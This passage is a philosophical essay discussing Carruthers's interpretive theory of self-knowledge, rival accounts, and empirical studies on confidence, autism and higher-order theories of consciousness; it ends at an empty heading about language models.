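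### Failures of attention

Nichols and Stich, Goldman, and Rey all hold that people have direct access to their own thoughts but also rely on some self-interpretation. Carruthers calls such theories dual-method theories and asks when people use each method. Confabulation often concerns everyday thoughts in situations where people should have been paying attention to them. If people ever have direct access, he says, they should have had it then.

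In his comments on Carruthers, Rey answers that mistakes don't show that someone lacks an ability. People attending to one thing can fail to see another in plain view (inattentional blindness), and they can miss what they don't expect, such as a black heart in a pack of cards shown quickly. Nobody concludes that they can't see. To show that people can't introspect, Rey says, researchers would have to find that they fail across the board, even without distractions. Instead, people seem to remember the attitudes they had a moment ago and usually to act in line with them.

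Rey also denies that he needs to give a general account of when people introspect, because nobody has a general account of when people pay attention. People may overlook an attitude because of a wish, an expectation or more striking evidence. The student's wish to seem less bad gives her a reason to ignore her original belief.

Carruthers replies that both sides agree that people can attribute attitudes to themselves, but disagree about how they do it. He claims that only the ISA theory predicts which mistakes people will make, because it implies that they will misjudge their own attitudes when the same cues would mislead them about someone else's. Rey can explain these mistakes only by adding that each experiment distracted people from their own attitudes. Carruthers compares this to saying that fairies live at the bottom of the garden but disappear whenever someone looks.

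Rey is right that a theory of direct access doesn't require a complete theory of attention. But he needs a way to predict when attention will fail without looking at which reports were wrong. An experiment could provide one by directing some participants' attention to their current attitude before giving everyone the same misleading cue. If attention removed the errors, that would support Rey. MacCoun's finding that careful attention didn't improve people's reports can't settle this, because those reports were about what had influenced their judgements rather than about their current attitudes.

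### Internal tags

Rey's own theory, set out in full in *We Are Not All ‘Self‐Blind’*, is that people have non-sensory evidence about their attitudes. He proposes that the brain tags some of the representations its processes produce, much as a computer marks one program's files ".doc" and photographs ".jpg".

Suppose that the thought "the train will be late" can result from calm prediction or from fear. On Rey's view, a tag could record which process produced it. The representation supplies the thought's content, and the tag helps the person recognise her attitude to that content. She can then tell that she is afraid without hearing herself say so. The tags need not correspond one to one with everyday categories such as fear or resentment. A person may recognise resentment from a combination of tagged representations.

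Rey accepts that people can be wrong about their attitudes, that unconscious processes produce self-knowledge, and that people may use mindreading on themselves. He also accepts that they may sometimes match a pattern of tags without any real inference. He insists only that the tags give people extra evidence about themselves that nobody else has. His theory therefore predicts confabulation when people overlook their tags or give more weight to other evidence. He allows that people may rely only on sensory and outward evidence in bizarre cases, such as those of split-brain patients.

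Rey's main argument for tags concerns a person lying still with closed eyes, whose behaviour and surroundings give her almost nothing to interpret. In his example, Rey himself is lying awake with an ache in his leg and an itch in his ear. An advertising jingle and images of Paris are running through his head, and then he suddenly remembers a trifling encounter with a neighbour. He is confident that he is savouring the prospect of Paris, resents the neighbour and wishes the jingle would stop.

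He doubts that he could learn all this from his sensations and images. The same image of the neighbour would fit resentment at her remarks, guilt about his own, or irritation with the city for not marking the boundary between their properties. The principles people use to interpret others don't seem to help either. We interpret someone's behaviour by asking what she is trying to achieve, but a person lying awake seldom calls up images for a purpose.

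Rey compares the problem with vision. Flat patterns of light on the retina seem to contain too little information for seeing a three-dimensional scene, but vision scientists have partly explained how people do it. For example, Shimon Ullman proved a theorem about recovering an object's structure from its motion. Rey sees no reason to expect comparable principles that would let a person infer her attitudes from a few mental images.

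Carruthers answers that someone lying in bed can interpret her inner speech, just as a person on the telephone can hear fear, doubt or hope in what a friend says without seeing him. She also has images and feelings to interpret. He denies that drifting thoughts lack a purpose, because a person may have many fleeting goals that direct her thoughts without her being aware of them. Friends gossiping over coffee seldom think about each other's goals, yet they still hear particular attitudes in what the other says. For emotions such as resentment, Carruthers points to facial movements, posture and the way a remembered event can strike someone as wrong.

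Carruthers also questions how reliably people attribute thoughts to themselves in such cases. They forget most of what they think while their minds wander, and those thoughts rarely affect what they do later. Occasionally someone attributes to herself a decision to phone an old friend and then gets up to do it, but this doesn't show that people are generally reliable.

Rimkevičius describes a pilot study in which people resting in a brain scanner reported their experience at random moments, and they had no fewer sensory cues than usual. An earlier case study found that an expert meditator's experiences were more sensory than other people's. Both samples were very small. Even if the findings are typical, they show only that sensory cues are available when people lie still. Rey can accept this and still doubt that those cues are enough to tell one attitude from another.

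Neither side can settle the example without an independent measure of the attitude. Rey needs to show that people are right about it, and Carruthers needs to show that they could have inferred it from the available cues. Rey also has to explain what purpose the tags serve in the rest of the mind. Carruthers argues that this is difficult given research on source monitoring, which studies how people work out whether they saw, heard or imagined something they remember. If memories carried reliable tags for their source, people should have less need to work it out.

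### Monitoring and recognition

In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed that people have a mechanism used only for detecting their own mental states. If a person believes that whales are mammals, the mechanism can give her knowledge of that belief by copying the representation "whales are mammals" from her store of beliefs, putting "I believe that" in front of it, and returning the result to the store. It needs no information about what she has said or done.

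Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it. Their proposed mechanism only detects states; people explain and predict their own thoughts with the same body of knowledge they use for other people. The theory therefore predicts that people will confabulate about why they prefer a pair of stockings, but not normally about what they currently believe. This fits most of the evidence from Nisbett and Wilson. The theory would have much more difficulty explaining a clear case of someone misreporting a currently active belief.

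Nichols and Stich also cite evidence that young children can report their own knowledge, pretence and visual perspective before they can report other people's. According to Rimkevičius, Carruthers replies that the researchers' questions about self and others weren't equally difficult. A child could remember what she had seen herself, but had to work out what someone else had seen. For pretence, the comparison used two separate experiments that weren't designed to be compared.

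Alvin Goldman's theory in *Simulating Minds* (2006) is closer to the traditional idea of an inner sense. A person recognises that she is in a state of belief or desire from properties of the state itself, much as she recognises a colour. She then reuses the content of the state in her thought about it. To understand someone else, she imagines being in his situation, recognises the state this produces in her, and attributes it to him. On this view, people need self-knowledge to read other minds.

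Goldman's account also predicts few errors about current states, though recognition can fail as perception can. People have to reconstruct past states and causes in some other way, so they will confabulate about them more often. Both theories therefore predict roughly where interpretation should take over, which partly meets Carruthers's demand in step 3. Carruthers would answer that the essay experiments show people confabulating about current states too, but those experiments are now too uncertain to support the objection.

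### Outward-looking accounts

Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that a person can answer a question about her own belief by considering the world, without looking inward. If someone asks her whether she thinks there will be another world war, she thinks about international affairs, just as she would if asked whether there will be one.

Alex Byrne turned this into a rule: if P, believe that you believe that P. The reasoning seems mad, as the philosopher Matthew Boyle has said, because the fact that whales are mammals is no evidence that any particular person believes it. But anyone who reasons from the premise that whales are mammals already believes it, so the rule leads her to a true conclusion about herself. The rule works even if the premise is false. In his review of Carruthers's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Byrne gives the example of someone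 who wrongly thinks that Carruthers was born in Uganda. She can still use the rule to learn that she believes it.

Carruthers raises a dilemma for this account. Suppose a woman asks herself whether whales are mammals. If she answers in inner speech, she has a sentence to interpret, and the account becomes either a version of his own or a view on which she merely expresses her belief. If she judges silently, he argues, whatever applies the rule must receive the information that she is making this judgement, which would require an inner sense.

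Byrne accepts the second option but denies that it requires an inner sense. Someone who hears a kettle whistle can conclude that the water is boiling without first noticing her belief that the kettle is whistling. She can apply the rule about whales in the same way, by reasoning from what she believes. This is a good answer, because Carruthers doesn't think that people need to detect their premises in ordinary reasoning. It shows that direct access of this kind is possible, though not that people use the rule.

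On an outward-looking account, a person answers a question about her belief by thinking about the subject, so she should usually report the belief she has when she finishes. If an essay against her opinion has given her new arguments, her belief and her report may change together. The account therefore predicts few false reports of current beliefs, but allows that people can misreport what they believed earlier. It explains little about how people know the causes of their beliefs, because someone can't learn why she believes that whales are mammals by thinking about whales.

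The account also fits how people in the card swap described the photograph they were holding. But the question was partly about a past choice, and a person can't learn which photograph she chose by looking at the one in her hand.

### Avowal and commitment

*In My 'Mind's Eye'* (Macdonald, 2014) contrasts two explanations of why people seem to know their own minds especially securely. Detectivist views, such as Goldman's, attribute this security to something like an inner perception of one's mental states. Constitutivist views attribute it to a closer connection between having an attitude and ascribing it to oneself. For example, sincerely judging that one believes something may be part of what it is to believe it.

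Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) develops a related idea. If someone asks a woman whether she believes fees should rise, she can answer by considering the reasons and deciding what to believe. When she then says "I believe that fees should rise", she commits herself to the claim and has to defend it if challenged. Moran contrasts this with a patient who accepts, on her therapist's evidence, that she believes her brother betrayed her. She can report the belief, but she can't sincerely avow it if she sees no reason to think he betrayed her.

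On such accounts, confabulation about causes is unsurprising, because making up one's mind doesn't reveal what influenced it. But if avowing a belief partly creates it, a sincere report of a current belief will seldom be simply false. A student who says she slightly favours higher fees has taken on that opinion, even if she still acts like someone who opposes them. She is then inconsistent, or has failed to live up to her commitment. In the swap experiments, people who defended an opinion they had never given sometimes went on to hold it, which fits this idea well. *Carruthers and Constitutive Self-Knowledge* (2013) similarly argues that a constitutive theory is compatible with the research Carruthers cites and helps make sense of it.

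Carruthers would say that the student still opposes higher fees, because her stored belief hasn't changed. The experiments can't show which description is correct unless both sides agree on what counts as believing something.

Carruthers also anticipates the reply that philosophers are describing people, not the mechanisms in their brains. He allows that philosophers of perception can defend themselves this way. But on the traditional view of self-knowledge, people know their own thoughts in a very different way from how they know other people's. Evidence that they use the same method for both would contradict this.

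That is a good argument against claims about how people come to know their attitudes, but it doesn't affect the claim about commitment. A woman who says "I believe that fees should rise" commits herself to that view, but she commits nobody when she says "he believes that fees should rise". This would be true even if she used the same mental faculty in both cases. Moran's account may therefore explain some of the authority of self-reports without assuming that people have privileged access to their attitudes.

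### Autism

Autistic people often do worse than others on mindreading tests, so the ISA theory predicts that they will also have difficulty knowing their own minds. Goldman predicted instead that autism would leave self-knowledge intact, as did Nichols and Stich.

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, tested these predictions. (Carruthers was one of the authors.) They studied confidence, a form of metacognition, and asked whether an added mindreading task would disrupt it. The theories predict the following:

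| Theory | Less accurate confidence in autism? | Disruption by a mindreading task? |
|---|---|---|
| One system for self and others (Carruthers) | Yes | Yes |
| Two separate systems (Nichols and Stich) | No | No |
| Self-knowledge comes first (Goldman) | No | Yes |

The first experiment compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 others of similar age and IQ. On each of 60 trials, participants saw two patches and picked the lighter or the more densely dotted one. They then answered the question "Are you confident?" They won 30 points for a correct choice if they had answered "yes" and 10 if they had answered "no", and lost the same amounts for an incorrect choice.

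The researchers needed to measure how well people chose separately from how well their confidence tracked whether they were right. They used d′ to measure how well someone told the patches apart, and meta-d′ to measure how well her confidence distinguished her right answers from her wrong ones. Both are on the same scale, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives her metacognitive efficiency. If her d′ is 1.2 and her meta-d′ is 0.6, her efficiency is 0.5, so her confidence is much less informative than we would expect from her choices.

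The two groups were equally good at choosing, but average efficiency was 0.51 for the autistic participants and 1.45 for the others, a significant difference. In a second version of the task, instead of saying whether they were confident, participants chose between a triangle and a circle, which had the same payoffs as "yes" and "no" respectively. The autistic participants did no worse than the others on this gambling task.

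These results favour a single system, but autism might instead impair mindreading and self-knowledge separately. Nicholson and colleagues also acknowledge that a problem with self-knowledge might cause the problem with mindreading, as a modified version of Goldman's theory could allow. The correlations only weakly support a single system. Accuracy of confidence correlated at 0.24 with one mindreading test, which was significant only on a one-tailed test, and at 0.06 with the other.

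Other studies of autism have had mixed results. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, asked people to bet on their answers. In samples of students and the general population, people with more autistic traits were less accurate. But adults diagnosed with autism were as accurate as the comparison group, although they took longer. In *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*, autistic participants did worse than others at mentally rotating objects but had higher metacognitive efficiency. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* reviews earlier work and suggests that the results vary with the measure, the task and the participants' age.

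This variation makes it hard to use autism to decide between the theories. Betting may not require people to think about their confidence, so Carruthers can accept normal performance on it. Better-than-normal efficiency is harder for him to explain, unless the autistic people in that study were unusually good mindreaders or judged their performance in some other way.

### Schizophrenia

Some people with schizophrenia have passivity symptoms, in which they feel that someone else is controlling their movements or putting thoughts into their heads. Nichols and Stich argued that these patients have trouble monitoring their own minds but can still understand other people's, which would suggest that the two abilities depend on separate systems.

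Carruthers responds, as Rimkevičius explains, that when someone moves, or imagines moving or speaking, her brain predicts the sensory feedback and compares the prediction with what arrives. A fault in this comparison could make her own action or inner speech seem to come from somewhere else. The comparison involves no thoughts about mental states, so her mindreading faculty could be working normally on misleading information. Carruthers also considers it highly controversial whether schizophrenia in general impairs either self-knowledge or mindreading while sparing the other.

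In the exchange with Carruthers, Fuller used a related point against the ISA theory. A man may see a stranger touch her stomach and complain that she needs food, mistake her for his friend, and conclude that his friend is hungry. People don't seem to make this mistake about themselves. Nobody says, "Somebody believed that she was hungry, but it turned out not to be me." Fuller argued that if people used the same method to know their own minds and other people's, we might expect them to make this mistake in both cases.

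Carruthers answers that people can't be wrong about whose sensations and images they are aware of, because nobody else's are ever presented to them in the same way. But he thinks they can, in rare cases, make this mistake about attitudes. A patient who takes his own inner speech for a celebrity giving him orders is right that someone is urging him to act but wrong about who. Carruthers adds that schizophrenia is strongly associated with problems in understanding others, which is consistent with his theory. This association doesn't show that a single fault causes both problems, and a theory that posits a monitoring mechanism could also explain the patient's mistake as a fault in that mechanism.

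### A second task that disrupts confidence

Experiments on healthy people avoid some of these difficulties. In their second experiment, Nicholson and colleagues had university students do the confidence task either by itself or while listening to short phrases spoken by actors. After each phrase, the students heard two words and repeated the one that best described the speaker's state. For example, after "That's not what I was told", they had to choose between "uneasy" and "provoked". If judging one's own confidence uses the same mental resources as mindreading, judging the speakers' states should interfere with the confidence task.

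Confidence became less accurate, but the choices did not. The gambling task showed no significant effect. To find out whether any second task would make confidence less accurate, the researchers tested two new groups of 31 people. One group heard the same phrases but judged whether the speaker was male or female. The other made this judgement about phrases that actors had read in a neutral voice with the words in reverse order, so that listeners could hardly detect any feeling.

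| Second task | Choices (d′) | Confidence (meta-d′) | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Speaker's mental state | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Speaker's sex, normal phrases | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Speaker's sex, reversed phrases | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

Nicholson and colleagues conclude from the last column that mindreading in particular interferes with judgements of one's own confidence. Efficiency was significantly lower in the mindreading condition than in any other, and neither control task lowered it significantly.

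The other columns make this less convincing. The average of 0.02 is the mean of individual ratios of meta-d′ to d′. These ratios can become extreme when d′ is close to zero, and in this group their standard deviation was 3.98. Dividing the group's average meta-d′ by its average d′ instead gives 1.13 / 1.27, or about 0.89. For the control group, who judged the speaker's sex from the same phrases, it gives 1.14 / 1.23, or about 0.93. On this comparison, the mindreading task was hardly more disruptive than the control task.

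The researchers had anticipated that people might pick up the speaker's feelings automatically from normal phrases, which would explain the similarity. That makes the reversed phrases the important control. People who heard them had a higher meta-d′ than the mindreading group, 1.43 compared with 1.13. But the standard deviations were 0.83 and 1.05, so in groups of this size the difference could easily be due to chance. The control participants were also separate, somewhat older groups tested in a later experiment.

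Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between emotion words that keep changing may be harder than repeatedly choosing "male" or "female", so the disruption might come from a greater demand on attention or working memory. However, *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement* reports that a heavier load on working memory didn't reduce metacognitive efficiency, though efficiency was fairly low in all conditions. A better test would randomly assign people to one of two equally difficult second tasks, only one of which required mindreading.

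Brain studies haven't resolved the matter. In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, Mattes and Soutschek (2025) applied a weak current to an area at the front of the brain that earlier studies had linked to both metacognition and mindreading. Their 35 participants judged which of two circles contained more dots and rated their confidence. They also said where a character would think a ball was after someone had moved it in her absence. Stimulation lowered confidence but had no detectable effect on how well confidence tracked accuracy or on mindreading.

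This does not support a shared system, but it is weak evidence against one, because the current may have affected only part of the network. *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty* reports entirely different neural representations for monitoring one's own performance and for judging another person's. Carruthers expects some differences even with a single system, since people have more information about themselves and care more about it.

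### Confidence that comes from cues

People can have good reason to be confident in an answer without knowing anything about how they reached it. One source of confidence is fluency, the ease with which they perceive, remember or decide something. If correct answers usually come to mind more easily than incorrect ones, someone who is more confident in her easy answers will usually be right about which to trust. She can judge by how quickly and easily an answer comes, without observing the process that produced it.

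Fluency can also guide behaviour without any thoughts about one's own mind. In research with monkeys, an animal picks the longest of several lines and then chooses a high-risk or a low-risk symbol, as in the gambling task. Some researchers think that monkeys choose well because they know how uncertain they are. Nicholson and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which is that an easy choice feels pleasant, making the high-risk symbol seem attractive, while a difficult choice feels unpleasant. A monkey could respond to these feelings without thinking that it was sure or unsure. This would also explain why autistic participants did well at the gambling task but poorly when they had to say whether they were confident.

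The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks such feelings show that people have a second way of managing their own minds, separate from mindreading. In her comments on Carruthers, she cites a 2010 experiment by Koriat and Ackerman in which people studied pairs of items for as long as they liked and predicted which they would remember. They tended to spend longest on the difficult pairs, and correctly predicted that they were less likely to remember those. People who watched someone else do the task assumed instead that longer study leads to better memory. Yet none of the people who studied the pairs reported using study time as a cue.

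The same kind of cue can mislead. In another study that Proust cites, people who recalled six childhood events rated their memory of childhood as better than people who recalled twelve did, presumably because recalling twelve was harder. An observer who went by the number of events would have judged better.

Proust also says when people rely on each method, as step 3 requires. They tend to use fluency when they are distracted, in a good mood or not very interested in the task. They reason more explicitly when they are motivated, in a bad mood or told that their surroundings may have made the task feel easy.

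Carruthers accepts that people use fluency to manage their thinking, but he denies that a feeling of ease is knowledge of an attitude. He argues that the feeling only becomes the judgement "I am confident" when the mindreading faculty interprets it. He also uses this faculty to explain Koriat and Ackerman's result. People who did the task had a chance to learn, unconsciously, how effort relates to memory, whereas observers had to rely on their explicit beliefs about learning. The faculty's inner workings aren't globally broadcast, so people couldn't report the cue they had used.

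On either view, a person who judges her memory by how hard it was to learn something has privileged access, because nobody else can feel that difficulty. This alone can make her more accurate than an observer, even without direct access to the process that stored the memory.

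## What higher-order theories of consciousness require of self-access

If people can learn about their own attitudes only by interpreting themselves, theories that explain consciousness through self-awareness may require a kind of self-access that people don't have. Higher-order theories start from the transitivity principle, according to which a mental state is conscious only if the person in it is in some way aware of being in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives the example of a driver who "comes to" after daydreaming at the wheel. He must have been seeing the road, or he would have crashed. But he wasn't aware of seeing it, so higher-order theorists say he saw it unconsciously.

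Not every kind of awareness of a mental state makes that state conscious. Suppose a woman consciously infers, from a session with her psychiatrist, that she wants to kill her boss. She is now aware of the desire, but it may still not feel like a conscious desire. Higher-order theorists therefore have to say what kind of awareness a conscious state requires, and they disagree about how direct it must be.

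### Rosenthal's condition

On David Rosenthal's theory, a state is conscious when it is accompanied by a thought that one is in it, and this thought "must not seem subjectively to rely on an inference or observation" (quoted in Closer to Truth's *Rosenthal's Higher-Order Thought*). An inference may still have produced the thought, as long as the person isn't aware of the inference (Rosenthal and Weisberg, 2008, *Higher-order theories of consciousness*).

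For example, a man might unconsciously notice that he is smiling and walking with a bounce, and unconsciously infer that he feels cheerful. On Rosenthal's view, the man's cheerfulness is then conscious. If he had consciously reasoned his way to the same conclusion, that thought would not have made his cheerfulness conscious.

According to Rosenthal, higher-order thoughts seem immediate because they are usually unconscious. A woman is aware of her toothache because she has a thought about it, but she isn't aware of having this thought, so her awareness of the toothache doesn't seem to come from anywhere. This also prevents an infinite regress, since the higher-order thought doesn't need another thought about it to make the toothache conscious. The higher-order thought becomes conscious only when she has a further thought about it, as she does when she deliberately introspects.

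The condition is easy to meet. Suppose the psychiatrist's patient forgets how she learned of her desire but still thinks she has it. The thought no longer seems to rest on inference, so on Rosenthal's wording the desire should now be conscious, even though her access to it has not improved.

### The inner-sense alternative

Inner-sense theories require more of self-access. In the versions that David Armstrong and William Lycan defended, a state is conscious when its owner perceives it through a mechanism that monitors her mental states, much as her eyes monitor her surroundings. This access would be privileged, because nobody else could use her mechanism to perceive her states.

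Scott Sturgeon pointed out that an inner sense should sometimes malfunction. A woman looking at a tomato might have a perception of red that her inner sense registers as a perception of orange. She would then be inclined to say both "It's red" and "It seems orange to me", without having reasoned her way to either. This never seems to happen. Carruthers added that the mechanism would have to be almost as complex as the visual system, and that nobody had a plausible account of why it would have evolved. Lycan has since given up the theory. He now thinks that attention to a state may be enough to make it conscious, and sees little reason to think that attention works by representing the state.

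Rosenthal and Weisberg also cite confabulation as evidence against inner sense. They argue that people are sometimes aware of being in states they aren't in, and that this awareness can't be monitoring anything. But they cite Nisbett and Wilson, whose participants were mostly wrong about what had caused their responses, not about which states they were in. An inner sense could also sometimes be wrong and still monitor people's states most of the time.

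### The argument against conscious attitudes

Carruthers's argument that attitudes are never conscious has two premises:

1. An attitude is conscious only if the person is aware of it in a way that doesn't depend on interpretation.
2. People are only ever aware of their attitudes through interpretation.
3. So attitudes are never conscious.

The second premise comes from his ISA theory. The first is supposed to come from higher-order theories, but not all of them include it. *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* gives a stronger version of the usual requirement, that the higher-order state must not arise through inference or observation, and a weaker version, that it must not *seem* to. The argument needs the stronger version, but Rosenthal holds the weaker one.

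Carruthers's own theory implies people usually meet the weaker condition. He says people's interpretation of their own speech is "rarely if ever consciously interpretive". Someone who accepts both his theory of self-knowledge and Rosenthal's theory of consciousness should therefore conclude that many beliefs and decisions are conscious, because people attribute them to themselves through inferences they don't notice.

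Carruthers anticipated this. According to Peters (2014), in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, Carruthers treated Rosenthal's theory as the one exception but set it aside. If unconscious inference were enough, a person could have a conscious pain just because she had unconsciously inferred from her behaviour and circumstances that she was in pain, which Carruthers found "extremely hard to accept". When he later summarised the argument in an interview with Ayan, *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, he left out the exception and listed Rosenthal among those who think that conscious states are the ones people know about without interpreting themselves.

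The pain example is a good objection to Rosenthal's account of pain, but it gives less support to the first premise, which is about attitudes. A conscious pain has to feel like something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists think a judgement can be conscious in another sense, because of its role in the mind, without feeling like anything. If a woman unconsciously infers from her inner speech that she has decided to take the train, it isn't absurd to call her decision conscious.

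Rosenthal can't simply limit the weaker condition to attitudes, though, because he offers a single account of all conscious states. Carruthers and Gennaro (2026) suggest in their recently revised encyclopedia entry that a higher-order theorist could, and perhaps should, require that awareness of an experience not depend on self-interpretation. This would deal with the pain example. But a theorist who applied the same requirement to attitudes would be accepting Carruthers's first premise.

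Inner-sense theorists explain consciousness by a monitoring channel. To hold that attitudes can be conscious, they have to deny the second premise and claim that the channel reaches beliefs and decisions. Any evidence that people have no such channel counts against their view, but Rosenthal can accept it.

Peters defends inner sense by distinguishing access to an attitude from knowledge of it. To know that she believes it will rain, a woman has to classify her state as a belief. But she might perceive the state without classifying it, as someone can see an object without knowing what it is. A higher-order thought with the content "I am in *that*" could likewise point to the state without classifying it. The ISA theory says people have to interpret themselves to classify their attitudes, so it doesn't rule out direct awareness that involves no classification.

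This shows that the two theories are compatible, but not that anyone has such awareness. Carruthers objects that we have no independent reason to believe in a second mechanism alongside mindreading. Peters replies that this mechanism might be needed to make a state's content available across the mind. Peters would also have to explain why the mindreading faculty, which often has poor evidence about a person's attitudes, doesn't use it.

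### Sensations, beliefs and decisions

The argument largely does not apply to sensations, because Carruthers allows direct access to them. A person's awareness of her toothache can therefore satisfy even the stronger condition. Carruthers also exempts some desires and emotions, along with judgements that are part of a perception, such as seeing a shape as a dog. Philosophers developed higher-order theories largely to explain why experiences feel like something, and the argument does not affect most of those experiences.

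The argument does apply to judgements, decisions and intentions that aren't part of a perception. Carruthers told Ayan that when people say they have just had a thought, they usually mean inner speech or a mental image. But he denies that a sentence in inner speech can be a judgement. As Peters explains, Carruthers thinks a judgement settles a question and is immediately available to guide action. A man can say to himself "It will rain today" without judging that it will, and then leave his umbrella at home.

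In an article for Oxford University Press, Carruthers says that beliefs, goals and decisions work in the background, selecting the images and sentences that do become conscious. He thinks people can still act freely. In the interview with Ayan, he says that conscious reflection affects what people do, and that being free means acting in accordance with one's own reasons, conscious or not.

Under Rosenthal's condition, a decision can be conscious, but perhaps only after the person has made it. Suppose a woman decides to take the train, says so in inner speech, and unconsciously interprets the sentence. She is then aware of her decision without seeming to infer it, so the decision is conscious. Her awareness came too late to help her make the decision, but it could still affect what she does next, such as whether she tells a friend. Rosenthal and Weisberg accept that there is some delay, citing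 experiments by Benjamin Libet and Patrick Haggard as evidence that people become conscious of their states slightly after the states occur.

However, they disagree with Carruthers about whether awareness of a thought comes before speech. They point out that people switch easily between "It's raining" and "I think it's raining", and often can't remember which they said. They think the best explanation is that the speaker already had a higher-order thought about what she was thinking. But on Carruthers's account, a person can say "I believe that whales are mammals" before she has any thought about her belief. If he is right, the ease of such reports isn't evidence that higher-order thoughts come first.

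### Mistaken and empty higher-order thoughts

A higher-order thought can be wrong by misdescribing a state that the person is in, which *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* calls "mild" misrepresentation, or by being empty, meaning that the person isn't in any such state. As an everyday example of a mistake about one's own state, Carruthers told Ayan that he sometimes feels nervous or irritated, then suddenly realises that he is actually hungry.

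Joseph Levine and Karen Neander asked what it would be like for someone to have a sensation of red while being aware of it as green. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that it would be like seeing green, because how a state appears to a person depends only on her higher-order awareness. For the same reason, Rosenthal holds that a person who thinks in the right way that she is seeing red has a conscious experience of red, even if the thought is empty because she isn't in any visual state.

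Rosenthal cites the real case of dental patients who feel pain during drilling even though the relevant nerves are dead. Fear and the drill's noise and vibration seem to make them think they are in pain. Once the dentist explains that the nerves are dead, they feel only the vibration. Rosenthal thinks the thought alone produces the conscious experience of pain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the patients may be vividly imagining pain, or that expecting pain may cause it, much as expecting relief can reduce it. In either case, the thought would be about a state the patients are actually in. Their reports can't show which explanation is correct, because all three explanations predict that the patients will say it hurts.

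Ned Block objects more broadly that pain is awful, and that it would be surprising if merely thinking one is in pain were awful in the same way. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that consciousness is a matter of how one's mind appears to one, so seeming to be in pain is enough for conscious pain. This doesn't explain how a thought could have the unpleasantness and arousal that make pain matter.

Some higher-order theorists reject Rosenthal's answer too. Rocco Gennaro argues that nothing is conscious unless both the state and the thought about it exist, because the theory was meant to explain what makes the state conscious. Others hold that a conscious state represents itself, which rules out awareness of a state that doesn't exist, but Rosenthal and Weisberg point out that a state could still misrepresent itself. Lane and Liang's *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation*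 (2008) argues that cases of radical confabulation are counterexamples to Rosenthal's theory, at least on the interpretation that best suits its use in science.

Ordinary confabulation is weaker evidence of empty higher-order thoughts than it may seem. A higher-order thought is about the person's current mental state, but most confabulation experiments test what people say about causes or past choices.

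The essay experiments come closer. Carruthers believes that students in these experiments still oppose higher fees but come to think that they slightly favour them. If a student's thought doesn't seem to her to rest on inference, then on Rosenthal's view it is for her as if she consciously favoured higher fees, and nothing about how this seems to her would reveal the mistake. Nobody has clearly shown that this happens, but Rosenthal's theory allows it.

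An empty thought about an attitude would have different consequences from an empty thought about pain. A defender of Rosenthal can say that someone who seems to herself to be in pain is suffering, whatever the state of her nerves. But a student who only thinks she favours higher fees might still vote against them.

### Carruthers's change of theory

Carruthers once held a higher-order theory. In books published between 1996 and 2005, he argued that a state is conscious if it is available to cause a higher-order thought without inference, whether or not the thought occurs. He was trying to avoid a problem with Rosenthal's theory. Someone looking down on a city from a high window seems to be conscious of trees, roads, buildings and moving cars all at once, and on Rosenthal's theory this would seem to require either a huge number of thoughts about what she is seeing or a few very complicated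 ones.

Carruthers also argued that being available to the mindreading faculty changes what a perception represents. A perception of green then represents both green and the experience of green. On this view, the second content depends on the first, so the two can't conflict, and awareness of an experience can't be mistaken or empty. Rosenthal objected that merely being disposed to have a thought about a state doesn't make a person aware of it.

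This earlier theory requires direct access to experiences, which the ISA theory allows, so Carruthers could have kept both. But he gave up higher-order theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he decided he could explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states without them, and answered his earlier arguments that he couldn't. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), he defended a global-workspace account, on which a state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it globally. He still thinks his old theory was better than Rosenthal's.

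On the new account, a pain can be conscious even if its owner has no thought about it, so mistakes in self-interpretation don't determine which states are conscious. But Carruthers still denies that decisions are conscious, and his paper *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017) reaches this conclusion on both kinds of theory. He argues that if the brain broadcast decisions, the mindreading faculty would receive them, and people could know about their decisions without interpretation.

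Peters replies that the faculty may not take in everything the brain broadcasts. Carruthers thinks the faculty evolved to use only certain kinds of information, such as other people's visible behavior and one's own inner speech. If so, the brain could broadcast a decision that the faculty never picks up, and the decision would be conscious even though the person could know about it only through interpretation. Carruthers also argues that all the evidence for global broadcast concerns sensory information. This is a reason to doubt that attitudes are broadcast, but it doesn't show that they aren't.

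### Monitoring that can go wrong

Several recent higher-order theorists allow for errors in how the brain monitors itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2006 study in which Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found conditions that impaired people's reports of what they saw but not their ability to tell the stimuli apart. Self-monitoring can therefore get worse while the perception that guides a person's choices stays equally good. But this evidence is about vision and doesn't show how well people monitor their beliefs or decisions.

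Lau has since proposed that an automatic process classifies activity in sensory areas as reflecting the outside world, imagination or noise. If the process misclassifies noise, a person may seem to see something that isn't there. Stephen Fleming, who studies metacognition, treats awareness of a perception as the result of an inference about one's own perceptual state. Neither proposal requires perfect access to one's own states. Both are compatible with Rosenthal's condition if the person doesn't notice the process, but not with a condition that rules out unconscious inference.

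In *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of* (2019), the philosopher Richard Brown describes "non-relational" models, on which the higher-order state determines what an experience is like. He defends a theory of this kind, which applies even to the most extreme error, where the person represents a state that doesn't exist. Poor monitoring could then make her wrong about the perception behind her experience, but not about what the experience is like. Rosenthal objected in 2022 that the conscious state is the perception itself, and that people are hardly ever conscious of their higher-order states.

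## What the interpretive account would mean for a language model

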